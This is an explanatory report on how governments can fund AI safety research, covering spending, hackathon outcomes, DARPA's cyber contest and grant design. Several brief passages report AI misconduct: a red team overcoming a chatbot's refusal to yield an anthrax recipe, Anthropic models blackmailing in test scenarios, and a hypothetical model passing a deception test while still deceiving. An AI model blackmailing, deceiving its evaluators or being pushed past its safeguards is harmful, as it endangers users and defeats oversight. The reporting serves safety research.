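# Public funding of AI safety research: how governments can sustain and organise it beyond hackathons

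## What is AI safety research, and why might a state pay for it?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, and how to find, measure and reduce that harm. Most of it today concerns large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI companies do a good part of the work, and universities, charities and, since late 2023, a few government institutes do the rest. A government that wants more of this research often starts with a hackathon because it is cheap and quick. Teams spend one to a few days building prototypes, and a jury picks winners. Deciding what to fund after that is harder, and depends on what the research consists of and why taxpayers should pay for it.

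### What the researchers do

Evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. The New York Times, in a report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, describes a test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). The institute had models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and the models were much faster.

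Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving properly in conditions its makers did not foresee, including deliberate attacks. The same report describes UK AISI's red team, staff who attack a system to expose its weaknesses. They asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and when it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The team passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness.

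Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. For example, Anthropic trained a model on documents explaining the company's "constitution", a written account of the values it wants the model to have, and on stories illustrating those values. The model's blackmail rate in fictional test scenarios fell from 65% to 19%. In *State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) calls the result promising but adds that nobody has yet established whether the gain holds in ordinary use.

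Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. By studying its weights, they showed that it turned each number into a rotation around a circle and combined the rotations, a method nobody had programmed into it. Doing the same for a model as large as those behind ChatGPT is far harder.

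AI safety research is separate from regulation and standard-setting. Regulators make rules and punish those who break them, and standards bodies write down agreed procedures, for instance for testing a product. UK AISI can break a model's safeguards and tell the company, but it cannot order the company to fix them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) also lists research problems separately from governance measures. It explains that governance depends on research because present tests can sometimes demonstrate that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A law requiring companies to test their models would therefore provide less safety than it appears to until someone improves the tests.

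### The argument for public money

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and people who did not pay for it are hard to exclude. A published method for detecting when a model is lying is one example. Every developer can use it, but the one that paid for it gets only a fraction of the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for others to fund the work. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes safety research as a public good and treats the resulting underinvestment as a coordination problem among developers.

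As a remedy, it proposes a matching fund based on a formula called quadratic finance. Developers put money into the projects they want, and the state tops up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is (√1+√1+√1+√1)², or $16 million, and the state pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the total is (√4)², or $4 million, and the state pays nothing. Public money therefore goes to work that many developers value. Developers could cheat by funding each other's projects to draw the top-up, and the proposal calls for defences against this.

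*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that exploratory research has to be paid for up front, whatever comes of it, and that its results spill over to others, which is the standard rationale for public research grants. The paper also raises the question of whether safety research counts as primary research at all, and concludes only that undersupply of the exploratory kind is a strong suspicion. It seems right to limit the argument to exploratory work, because a company that repairs a fault in its own chatbot gets most of the benefit and can pay for the repair itself.

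*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier, which builds the underlying system, may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit of its spending. The model is not backed by data.

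Another argument for public funding is that companies have reasons to keep safety research secret, since publishing a technique helps their rivals and publishing a failure embarrasses them. *Noahpinion's 23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) recommends that companies return to their earlier openness, when OpenAI published the architecture and training recipe of its GPT-3 model in 2020 and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how performance grows with computing power. This evidence is indirect, because both examples concern making models more capable, and companies still publish safety results, such as Anthropic's blackmail figures. Public funding does not guarantee openness either. According to The Indian Express, UK AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

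Other questions need a party with no product to sell. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created UK AISI, told the New York Times. The institute's record gives him some support, since it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, even though the big developers have their own safety teams. A university or charity could also test models independently, but a state institute has the advantage of working with security agencies on subjects such as biological weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

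### The argument against

AI companies already have many of the researchers and the models. UK AISI pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. The staff do not learn how the leading models were made. Computing capacity has also shifted to companies. *Science|Business' State of AI 2025* reports that public bodies such as universities controlled 60% of AI computing capacity in 2019 and now control less than 20%. Companies can afford $7 billion systems, while government projects reach about $600 million at most.

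Companies can also move quickly. *The Next Web's Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes a safety research project that Anthropic gave to nine AI agents working in parallel. They closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This was the company's own demonstration, on a problem where progress could be scored, which isn't possible in much safety research. Still, few public funders could get a grant agreement signed at that cost or in that time.

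If companies would do the research anyway, public money merely replaces theirs. Additionality means the research that happens only because of the public money. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) starts from this idea and identifies which research companies are likely to do themselves, so that governments and philanthropists can look at the rest. It adds that the approach should be promising, that it should not do harm alongside its benefits, and that the institution should suit the work, as universities may suit interpretability.

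A government might also get more research without funding it directly. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, lists several ways: naming neglected topics as official priorities, offering tax incentives, or writing research commitments into agreements with industry. Some topics lack money only because funders have not noticed them, and naming those topics as priorities is a cheap fix. Tax incentives, like direct funding, cost the treasury money.

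These objections apply most strongly to research that needs both access to the internals of a frontier model (one of the few most capable AI systems) and a great deal of computing power. They apply much less to checking companies' claims or to exploratory work that no product depends on.

### What anyone spends

No single ledger exists, and the estimates count different things.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the fullest list of foundation funding. Its entries add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The compiler took the $400 million from the foundation's public list of grants. For the adviser Longview Philanthropy, the compiler got the 2026 figure by doubling the half-year rise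 in a running total on its website. The totals count some money twice, when one funder gives to another, and they cover much more than technical research, including the welfare of AI systems and biosecurity.

Funding estimates depend heavily on which work they include. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's funding of technical alignment and oversight projects at about $12 million for 2024, while the bulletin puts the same foundation at $400 million a year later. Growth cannot plausibly account for a thirtyfold difference, so most of it must come from what each source included.

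Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) instead counts recipients and projects that 11 major American safety organisations will spend $133 million in 2025, "less than frontier labs burn in a day". That comparison depends on which labs are included. Anthropic's operating expenses that year were $12.65 billion, so $133 million would have covered nearly four days of that one company's expenses.

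Government spending is hard to express as a yearly figure because states announce totals for whole programmes. Britain has backed UK AISI with £360 million. Transformer also lists £59 million for a programme at ARIA, the country's agency for high-risk research, and £15 million for the Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads with other governments and companies. CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Adding these figures would combine money from different years and probably count some of it twice.

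Companies spend the most on AI safety research but disclose the least about it. Anthropic's draft prospectus gives no figure for safety research, according to *The Indian Express' $2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), though the company said in a blog post that safety took 6% of its research computing power in one sample week of July 2026. *The Indian Express' What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts its computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates from the company's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Six percent of 73% of $8.95 billion is about $390 million for six months. This estimate could be well off in either direction, because it treats one July week as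 typical of half a year, counts computing for free users as research, and leaves out salaries. Even at half that estimate, Anthropic's yearly spending on safety computing would be in the same range as everything the listed foundations gave in 2025.

Others measure the field by counting the people who work in it. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* does this, but for many organisations it relies on guesses about what fraction of the staff worked on safety. A reader also objected that its non-technical list included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic and OpenAI.

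All of these sums are small compared with spending on AI development. Benaich puts the 2026 capital spending plans of four American technology companies at about $733 billion, and the foundations' expected $1.8 billion is about 0.25% of that. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because data centres also serve customers and last for years. Anthropic's 6% is a fairer measure of how a developer divides its research effort. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety.

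Some economists think the right amount is orders of magnitude larger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) starts from what Americans implicitly pay to avoid danger. At the usual values, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. His full model supports spending at least 1% in most scenarios, or more than $310 billion a year for the United States, as the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that even with a 1% chance of catastrophe, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. But that calculation assumes the payment removes the risk entirely, which no research programme can guarantee. Both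 results concern the value of safety and leave open how much of it another billion dollars would buy.

### A fixed share for safety

Fixing a proportion is one way to avoid the argument over amounts. Bengio and colleagues call on big technology firms and public research funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on the research problems they list and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They first made the call in October 2023, in an earlier version of their paper titled *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, as The Decoder reported at the time. The final version appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024. The proposal has no enforcement mechanism, and including "ethical use" makes it broader than safety research. For a government, the one-third share would apply to whatever it already spends on AI research.

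In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Because that amount was fixed, it became a smaller share of the company's total computing power as OpenAI bought more chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes that government require companies to devote one set percentage of their computing power to outside customers and another to safety research, ideally done in the open.

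Gan has modelled what such a rule might achieve for a single company that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. In the model, raising the safety share to 14.8% by taking computing power from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, and making the same sacrifice early cuts it to 51%. The 75% is an assumption taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, so only the direction and rough proportions of these results matter. The model also assumes diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth. In practice, an inspector can count chips but would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research, and Gan's fixed rules perform worst when safety work also makes models more capable.

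A share sets how much a government spends, but not who does the work. Governments have tried five lasting arrangements for that. A state research institute employs its own scientists to test advanced AI systems and study their risks. A grant programme pays outside researchers for projects they propose. A directed programme puts one person in charge of setting technical goals, choosing teams and stopping or redirecting them. With a university host, the research is based at one or more universities, sometimes with a small central office that sets priorities. Finally, an existing public agency, such as a national measurement laboratory, can add the research to its other duties.

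## What do hackathons and other short competitions produce?

*How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (Falk, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces hackathons to software developers in Silicon Valley in the late 1990s. Researchers know most about ordinary software hackathons, where teams leave dated records of their code. Nearly all the figures on AI safety hackathons come from the organisers.

### How long the projects last

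*Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (Wilson, 2021) reviews a study by Lukas McIntosh and Caroline Hardin, who followed 11,889 projects from American student hackathons affiliated with Major League Hacking in 2018 and 2019. They measured activity by counting "commits", the dated changes that programmers save to a project's online code repository. About 77% of all commits came in the first week and 85% in the first month. Only 7% of the projects had any activity six months after the event.

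*What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) found an even steeper drop. The study started with 592 projects from 73 events on Devpost, a website where hackathon teams describe their work, then excluded online events, very small events and incomplete entries. Of the remaining projects, 35.3% had at least one commit after the hackathon. The share fell to 17.06% by the sixth day and to 3.55% after five months, though later papers tend to quote the "about 5%" in the paper's introduction. More than half of the teams had written on Devpost that they meant to continue.

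Suppose a ministry spends $100,000 on an event that produces 100 projects. At McIntosh and Hardin's rate, seven are still active after six months, at a cost of about $14,300 each. At the five-month rate that Nolte and colleagues measured, three or four are active, at about $28,200 each. The definition of "active" is generous, since one small correction is enough to count. These figures also leave out the participants' unpaid time and the cost of turning a surviving prototype into something people can use.

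Other projects sometimes reuse code written at hackathons. *One-off events?* (Imam Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues, 2022) searched a large database of open-source software for exact copies of files from 22,183 hackathon projects on Devpost. About a third of the code that teams had written during the events turned up in other projects, mostly small ones. Some of these matches are weak evidence of reuse, because an identical file may be a standard template that many programmers use. Most of the programmers who wrote the code did little to encourage reuse and did not know whether anyone was reusing it.

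*Computational Diplomacy* (2024) reports more hopeful results for "hackathons for good", which work on the United Nations' development goals. Average activity in their project repositories peaked during the event and then declined slowly over at least 700 days. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies, because a few very active projects can keep the average high even when most of the others are inactive.

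### Which projects continue

Nolte and colleagues compared the projects that stopped with those that continued. Starting on the code before the event roughly doubled a team's odds of continuing in the first six days afterwards, and each extra technology in the project raised the odds by 29%. Teams that won one of only a few prizes at a large hackathon were also more likely to continue during those six days. None of these factors predicted whether a project survived over five months.

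Projects were more likely to continue after the event if the team had varied skills, those skills suited the project, and the team had a plan to find users or money. On the scale used to measure skill match, a team in which everyone had every necessary skill was 53% less likely to stop at any given time than a team with none of them, but real teams differ by much less than that. Teams that made the most commits per day in the first week were more likely to give up later, perhaps because they were polishing a demonstration.

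These are correlations, and a scarce prize may go to projects that were already better. If the prize itself has an effect, the study detects it for about a week. A ministry that wants projects to last would probably do better to spend some of the prize money on supporting them in the months after the event.

Ratsoga and Primus (2023), in *Factors influencing post-hackathon project continuation in an African corporate setting*, interviewed 20 people, each from a different project, about hackathons that one company held between 2018 and 2020. The teams had abandoned 13 projects, were still working on four and had put three into use. The researchers deliberately chose some projects that had continued and some that had not, so these numbers don't show the share of hackathon projects that continue.

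The interviewees said that, to continue after the hackathon, a project needed money, a team with the right skills, and a fit with the company's operations. The company had not budgeted for this later work, so teams had to find their own funding, and their projects often joined a backlog behind other work. One participant said that without money to release staff from their usual jobs, the team's efforts were "at a standstill". Government departments also have backlogs and fixed budgets, so a prototype that no department has agreed to run is likely to stall too.

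Mentoring only partly helps hackathon winners develop their ideas afterwards. *Maximising Hackathon Impact*, by Emmanouil, Barlas and colleagues, describes three hackathons that the European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, funded in Italy, Greece and Bulgaria in 2023 and 2024. Participants produced 94 business ideas, and the organisers offered the 13 winners 60 hours of mentoring and business training. Most participants were satisfied, but it remained unclear how the ideas would reach the market.

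### What the repositories leave out

Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses teams that move their code to another repository, or that drop the code and use the idea in a different project. Wilson adds that many people attend to meet others and learn how programmers work together, which a project's files don't show.

*Hacktive Matter* (2025) describes scientific hackathons that were planned to produce this kind of benefit. At the end of each event, teams explained what their code still lacked and how they would finish it, and the organisers held several online meetings afterwards. Former participants also taught the methods to colleagues at their own universities who had not attended, which a count of commits would not include.

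For AI safety, recruiting researchers may matter more than the code a hackathon produces. If a $100,000 hackathon leads two capable engineers to become safety researchers, it could be good value even if all 100 prototypes are abandoned. To know whether the hackathon caused such career changes, someone has to follow the participants for a year or more and ask what they would have done otherwise.

### AI safety hackathons

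Apart Research, a non-profit organisation, has run dozens of weekend hackathons on AI safety. It treats the weekend as a filter. Participants write a short research report, the most promising join a "Studio" to develop a proposal, and some of those go on to a fellowship that aims at a published paper. In a fundraising post from November 2025, Apart Research gave these figures:

| Stage | Length | Results so far | Stated cost |
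|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | 48 hours | 5,000+ participants and 485 reports from 45 events | about $12,500 per event |
| Studio | 4–6 weeks | 45 participants since December 2024 | about $1,000 per person |
| Fellowship | 4–6 months | 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed papers | about $5,000 per person |

Apart also counts 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, or about one for every 170 hackathon participants. They include an engineer who joined METR, which tests advanced AI systems, "largely due to" his hackathon project. Another team obtained £60,000 in research grants from UK AISI with Apart's support, a rare documented case of a hackathon organiser's help leading to public research money.

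These results are encouraging, but Apart published them to attract donors and had no comparison group. People who spend a weekend on AI safety are already interested in it, and some would have found jobs in the field anyway. The papers also depended heavily on months of support after the hackathon. Apart originally had no Studio, so the table's three stages don't follow a single group of people.

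Hackathons cost less than the staff who support them. In an earlier appeal, Apart Research asked for $954,800 to run all its programmes for 12 months, including $691,200 for eight staff. It planned to publish 10 to 15 papers, which works out at $64,000 to $95,000 each, though the same budget would also pay for events and training. Apart warned that without new funding its work would stop in June 2025. It continued, and by early 2026 was reporting 55 events and more than 6,000 participants. A government that copied the hackathons without paying for the supporting staff should not expect the same papers or jobs.

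Local volunteers can make an event cheaper still. In June 2026, AI Safety México hosted two sites of a larger Apart hackathon, with 65 participants and 19 projects, for about $35 a head. Universities and a state innovation centre provided free venues. The event depended more on the time of its 42 organisers, speakers, judges, mentors and helpers than on money.

None of the Mexican participants had research experience in AI safety. Many arrived expecting to build a product, and mentors had to steer them towards a research question. One project went on to Apart's fellowship. That is a reasonable outcome for an introduction to the field, but a government looking mainly for research results would want more experienced participants or much more time.

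### Tasks that suit a few days

A short event works best when the task is clear from the start and a team can tell within hours whether its attempt has worked. Some AI safety work is like this. For example, METR used Apart's hackathons to collect hundreds of test tasks for AI systems and to spot people to hire. But nobody can show in a weekend that a training method will keep a model honest in situations its developers have not thought of.

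Finding flaws in software also gives quick feedback. In 2026 the British government ran weekly hackathons in which teams used frontier AI models to search government code that was already public. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings from nine government organisations in a month. The teams spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding.

One flaw in a major government digital service allowed outsiders to run their own commands on the service's automated system by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. This might have exposed the credentials that protected the code. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

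The £32 figure makes the exercise look better value than it was, because some findings concerned problems that departments already knew about and had guarded against, and the £13,000 excludes salaries. The models produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them, so the teams had to filter them carefully. Repairs still had to go through each department's normal process.

These sessions also differed from an ordinary hackathon in ways that probably helped. The teams met every week and built on whatever had worked the week before. They examined government code, which the departments already had people and procedures to repair. The centre plans a second phase with more departments and with code that is not public. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar exercise, a two-week search for faulty settings in the institute's own cloud computing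 platform.

Both exercises focused mainly on cyber defence, though they also showed how well the models perform outside artificial tests. A government could use the same format for narrow safety tasks, such as finding prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, if it had staff ready to check and act on the results.

Other government events have started to help the winners. In June 2026 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the chipmaker Nvidia held Hack for Impact, where hundreds of developers built tools for public services. DSIT's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) promised the strongest projects 160,000 hours of processing time, worth over £500,000, and offered winners mentors from the government's AI team.

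Although this event was not about AI safety, the same package would suit one that was, since computing power is expensive and beginners need advice. The package leaves open who will run the finished tools. One winner, WaitWise, identifies hospital patients whom the waiting-list system has missed, but it can't help them until a hospital adopts it. The planned UK-India Youth Hackathon will similarly offer mentoring and internships alongside cash, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms*.

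### A competition that lasted two years

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a much longer contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, explains that a similar DARPA contest from 2014 to 2016 instead used simplified programs on an artificial computer design.

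The new competition began with 42 teams. Seven got through the semifinal in August 2024, and DARPA (2024) awarded each $2 million. They then had a year to improve their systems for the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the finalists' code and the competition records. In the final, the systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits.

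The organisers planted 63 flaws in real software. They wrote most of them by hand so language models could not have seen the answers in training. A proof that a flaw existed earned one or two points and a working repair three to six, because a repair saves a developer more work. Late submissions could lose half their points. A team could also gain or lose up to seven points for linking its findings about the same flaw, since a wrong link would waste a developer's time.

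DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for such flaws. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

Teams found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25% in the semifinal, compared with 86% and 68% in the final. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the competition, because language models got better over the same year and the test changed. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists five code repositories for the semifinal and 28 for the final.

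DARPA puts the cost of each successful task at about $152. This covers the $359,000 the teams spent on computing and language models in the final round, but not the prizes or two years of engineering. The semifinal and final awards alone came to $22.5 million.

A longer contest also gives its organisers time to correct mistakes, whereas a weekend event usually ends before anyone can change a bad scoring rule. In the semifinal, a system had to prove that a flaw existed before it could get credit for repairing it, which penalised systems that were good at repairs but poor at finding flaws. For the final, the organisers tested each repair against every team's proofs, and they held three unscored practice rounds first.

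DARPA also required finalists to publish their systems as open-source software. It and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million for putting the technology to use after the competition. The Record reports that teams could claim this money only by showing that they had deployed the technology in critical infrastructure projects. Few hackathons pay for adoption in this way.

### When a prize works

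A prize suits a sponsor that can describe the result it wants and check whether someone has achieved it, but does not know which team or method will succeed. The AI Cyber Challenge met these conditions, since the organisers knew where the planted flaws were and the finalists could try very different designs. Team Atlanta, the winner, combined many independent ways of finding and repairing flaws, while another finalist kept its design simple and had AI write over 90% of the code. A grant committee would have had to choose between such approaches in advance.

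The drawback is that competitors carry the risk. A team that cares only about money should enter if its chance of winning multiplied by the prize is greater than its costs. If all 42 teams in the AI Cyber Challenge had had equal chances, each could have expected about $536,000 of the $22.5 million in semifinal and final awards. For a team of five working for two years, that is less than $54,000 per person per year. Some teams presumably entered because they thought their chances were better than average, wanted the reputation, or had a related product to sell. Groups without savings or an employer's backing are less able to take that risk, even if their ideas are good.

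Paying in stages reduces this problem. The $2 million awards funded seven teams for another year, and the computing credits meant they didn't have to pay for the final round themselves. But the sponsor has to commit more money before it sees the final result, so the prize starts to resemble a grant.

Competition can also change how people work. Falk and colleagues cite a review of 87 articles which found that large prizes motivate people to stand out, while a collaborative atmosphere improves creativity and teamwork. Most of the underlying research is case studies, which cannot show cause and effect. Still, a research team competing for millions has little reason to share a useful method before the contest ends, and DARPA's open-source rule addressed this only afterwards.

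The bigger obstacle for AI safety competitions is measurement. Competitors will work towards whatever earns points, so the test has to measure what the organisers want. Repairs to a planted software flaw can be scored fairly reliably, because the organisers can run the repaired program and see whether the attack still works. If a government offered a prize for a model that never deceives its users, the winner might be a model that had learned to pass the test while still deceiving users. Secret tests would help, but the government would still need researchers who understood deception well enough to design them.

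Prizes are also a poor way to pay for exploratory research, where the case for public money is strongest. A team may spend a year showing that a promising alignment method fails. That result would save other researchers time but win no prize. Grants suit such work better, and UK AISI's Challenge Fund is a grant scheme despite its name.

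## Does longer and steadier funding lead to better research?

Economists have mostly studied this question in biomedicine, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, publishes records of its grants. Almost none of the evidence comes from AI safety. In the medical studies, long-term funding seems to make established scientists somewhat bolder, and even a short break in funding drives some junior staff out of research.

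### Longer grants and riskier projects

A researcher on a one-year grant must soon have finished work to show, or the next grant may not come, so it makes sense to choose a project that is sure to work. With five years or more, the same researcher can try an idea, find after a year that it fails, and still have time for another. A long grant can also cover a doctoral student from start to finish. However, economic models of research also predict that people with secure funding may work less hard.

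*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American foundation that tolerates early failure, with similar scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The HHMI scientists published more heavily cited papers, but also more that few people cited, and they changed the direction of their research more often. This looks like risk-taking, because if HHMI had simply picked better scientists, they should have published fewer weak papers.

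Myers and Tham (2023) point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that HHMI's awards were larger and longer than NIH grants and came with fewer conditions, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. HHMI also chose its scientists, and comparing past records can't fully correct for whatever the selectors saw in them. These scientists were already among the best in their field, so the result may not hold for ordinary researchers.

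Myers and Tham tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size. They asked 4,175 American professors, from all the main fields, to imagine an unexpected grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length picked at random. Each professor chose, from five options, the two most important changes the grant would allow. Longer grants made professors with tenure (a permanent post) more likely to choose riskier projects. Professors without tenure showed no such effect, perhaps because universities would judge them before a long project could pay off. Both groups cared less about speed when the grant was longer.

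Professors said they would be more likely to expand their existing projects with larger grants and to try new directions with smaller ones. Neither the length nor the size of a grant changed their interest in making their work more accurate. Changing a grant's length or size by 15–30%, about as much as funders do in practice, moved the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. These answers were about hypothetical grants, and only 3.3% of the people invited completed the survey, though they resembled the rest in funding and publications.

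The survey also measured how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant is proportional to A^γ × D^(1−γ), where A is the amount, D is the number of years and γ is the weight on money. They estimated γ at about 0.77. With that weight, a professor offered $1 million over three years would be equally happy with about $860,000 over five. For the average grant in the experiment, professors valued an extra year at about $57,000, or 7% of the grant amount.

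Professors may place little value on longer grants because they expect other grants to follow. A new AI safety group with one funder can't count on that.

Grant length may affect who applies more than how they work. Researchers valued longer grants more if they avoided risk, needed little equipment or had trouble raising money elsewhere. A long but small grant would therefore appeal more to theorists than to people who run expensive experiments on AI models. It might also attract cautious applicants when the funder wants bold ones.

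### What a gap in funding does

The best evidence for steady funding concerns staff. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examined laboratories with an R01, the NIH's standard grant for an independent laboratory. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, and the scientist in charge can then apply to renew it. Among laboratories whose grants were renewed, the study compared those whose new money arrived at least 30 days after the old grant expired with those whose money arrived on time. About a fifth of renewed grants had such a gap, and the median gap was 88 days.

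The researchers then followed the staff through university payment records and tax data. In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap raised a staff member's chance of having no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of these people seem to have left the country, and nearly nine in ten published less afterwards. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than people whose laboratories had no gap.

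These laboratories had about eight people each, so a rise of 3 percentage points means roughly one extra person lost for every four laboratories with a funding gap. The number is modest, but the laboratories lost these people only because money the NIH had already decided to give them came late.

Doctoral students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after their doctorates) fared worst: their chance of having no job in the United States rose by 6.1 percentage points. The study found no such effect on professors, whose universities give them longer contracts.

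Tham and colleagues found no measurable loss of staff from funding gaps in laboratories with several R01 grants. The head of such a laboratory can move salaries to another grant until the late one arrives. The finding also makes the main result more believable, because if a hidden weakness in the laboratories with gaps had caused the staff losses, those with several R01s should have lost staff too.

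Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so universities apparently could not cover even a brief delay. One scientist described a technician who had already started another job when the money came. Another scientist's university had a union contract that required six months' notice to staff whenever funding was unconfirmed, so people could start looking for work long before the grant ran out.

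Funding gaps did not occur at random. For example, applications that needed a second attempt were more likely to arrive late, and Tham and colleagues adjusted for this. But their figures leave out the staff of laboratories whose grants ended permanently, and can miss people who left because they were worried before any gap began, so unsteady funding probably does more harm overall than they estimated.

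### The doubling of the NIH budget

Steadiness also matters for a programme's total budget. Congress doubled the NIH's budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* describes the increase as a surprise to the scientists who received it. Congress and the Bush administration then more or less froze the budget.

Universities had expanded as if the growth would continue. *The writing on the wall* describes a self-reinforcing expansion in which institutions competed by hiring more investigators and building more laboratories, made salaries depend more on NIH grants, and took on more trainees to do the work. According to *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*, the number of medical-school faculty with PhDs rose by 48% between 1993 and its peak in 2004, then fell slightly. The number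 of postdocs also grew quickly, but *Are Graduate Students Rational?* notes that the number of permanent faculty posts did not keep pace.

*The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* compares the five years up to 2003 with the five years up to 2015. The number of people applying for NIH project grants rose from about 60,000 to almost 90,000, while the number who got one stayed at about 27,500. An applicant's chance of getting at least one grant in five years therefore fell from about 46% to about 31%. Between 2003 and 2015, the NIH's budget lost 22% of its purchasing power.

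*Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that the doubling did not seem to produce a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research and made some problems worse, especially for younger researchers. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied the same episode. According to a summary by SSTI, an American science-policy organisation, they argue that rapid increases are much less effective than steady growth over a long period. They also favour giving grants to younger researchers over equally able older ones, because younger researchers have more years left to use what they learn.

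The NIH doubling is one case with no comparison group, so nobody knows what the NIH would have achieved without it. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* adds that the 2008 recession and the automatic federal budget cuts of 2013 made the shortage worse. Many of the trainees who failed to get university posts stayed in medicine by working in the drug and biotechnology industry.

A government new to AI safety could make the same mistake on a small scale. Suppose it has $20 million a year, and each grant costs $1 million a year for four years. If it starts 20 grants in the first year, it can't start another until the fifth, and anyone who finishes a doctorate in between will have nothing to apply for. If it starts five a year, it can take new applicants every year, but it will spend only $5 million in the first year and $10 million in the second. Agencies that lose unspent money at the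 end of the year have a strong reason to start all 20 at once.

The NIH's budget grew by about 15% a year while it was doubling. The foundations that pay for much of AI safety work expect to more than triple their spending between 2025 and 2026, so groups are hiring based on much faster growth than the NIH's. A government could help by planning to keep its own spending steady if the foundations cut back.

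### How far AI safety resembles biomedicine

The findings about funding gaps probably apply to AI safety too, since its researchers also need salaries and many work for small organisations. When Apart Research appealed for money to keep its hackathons going, it was in much the same position as a laboratory with only one R01 grant.

Biomedical staff earned less after a funding gap, but an AI safety engineer who leaves may earn far more at an AI company, and might even go on doing safety research there. The public programme would still lose someone who could test that company's models independently or train students.

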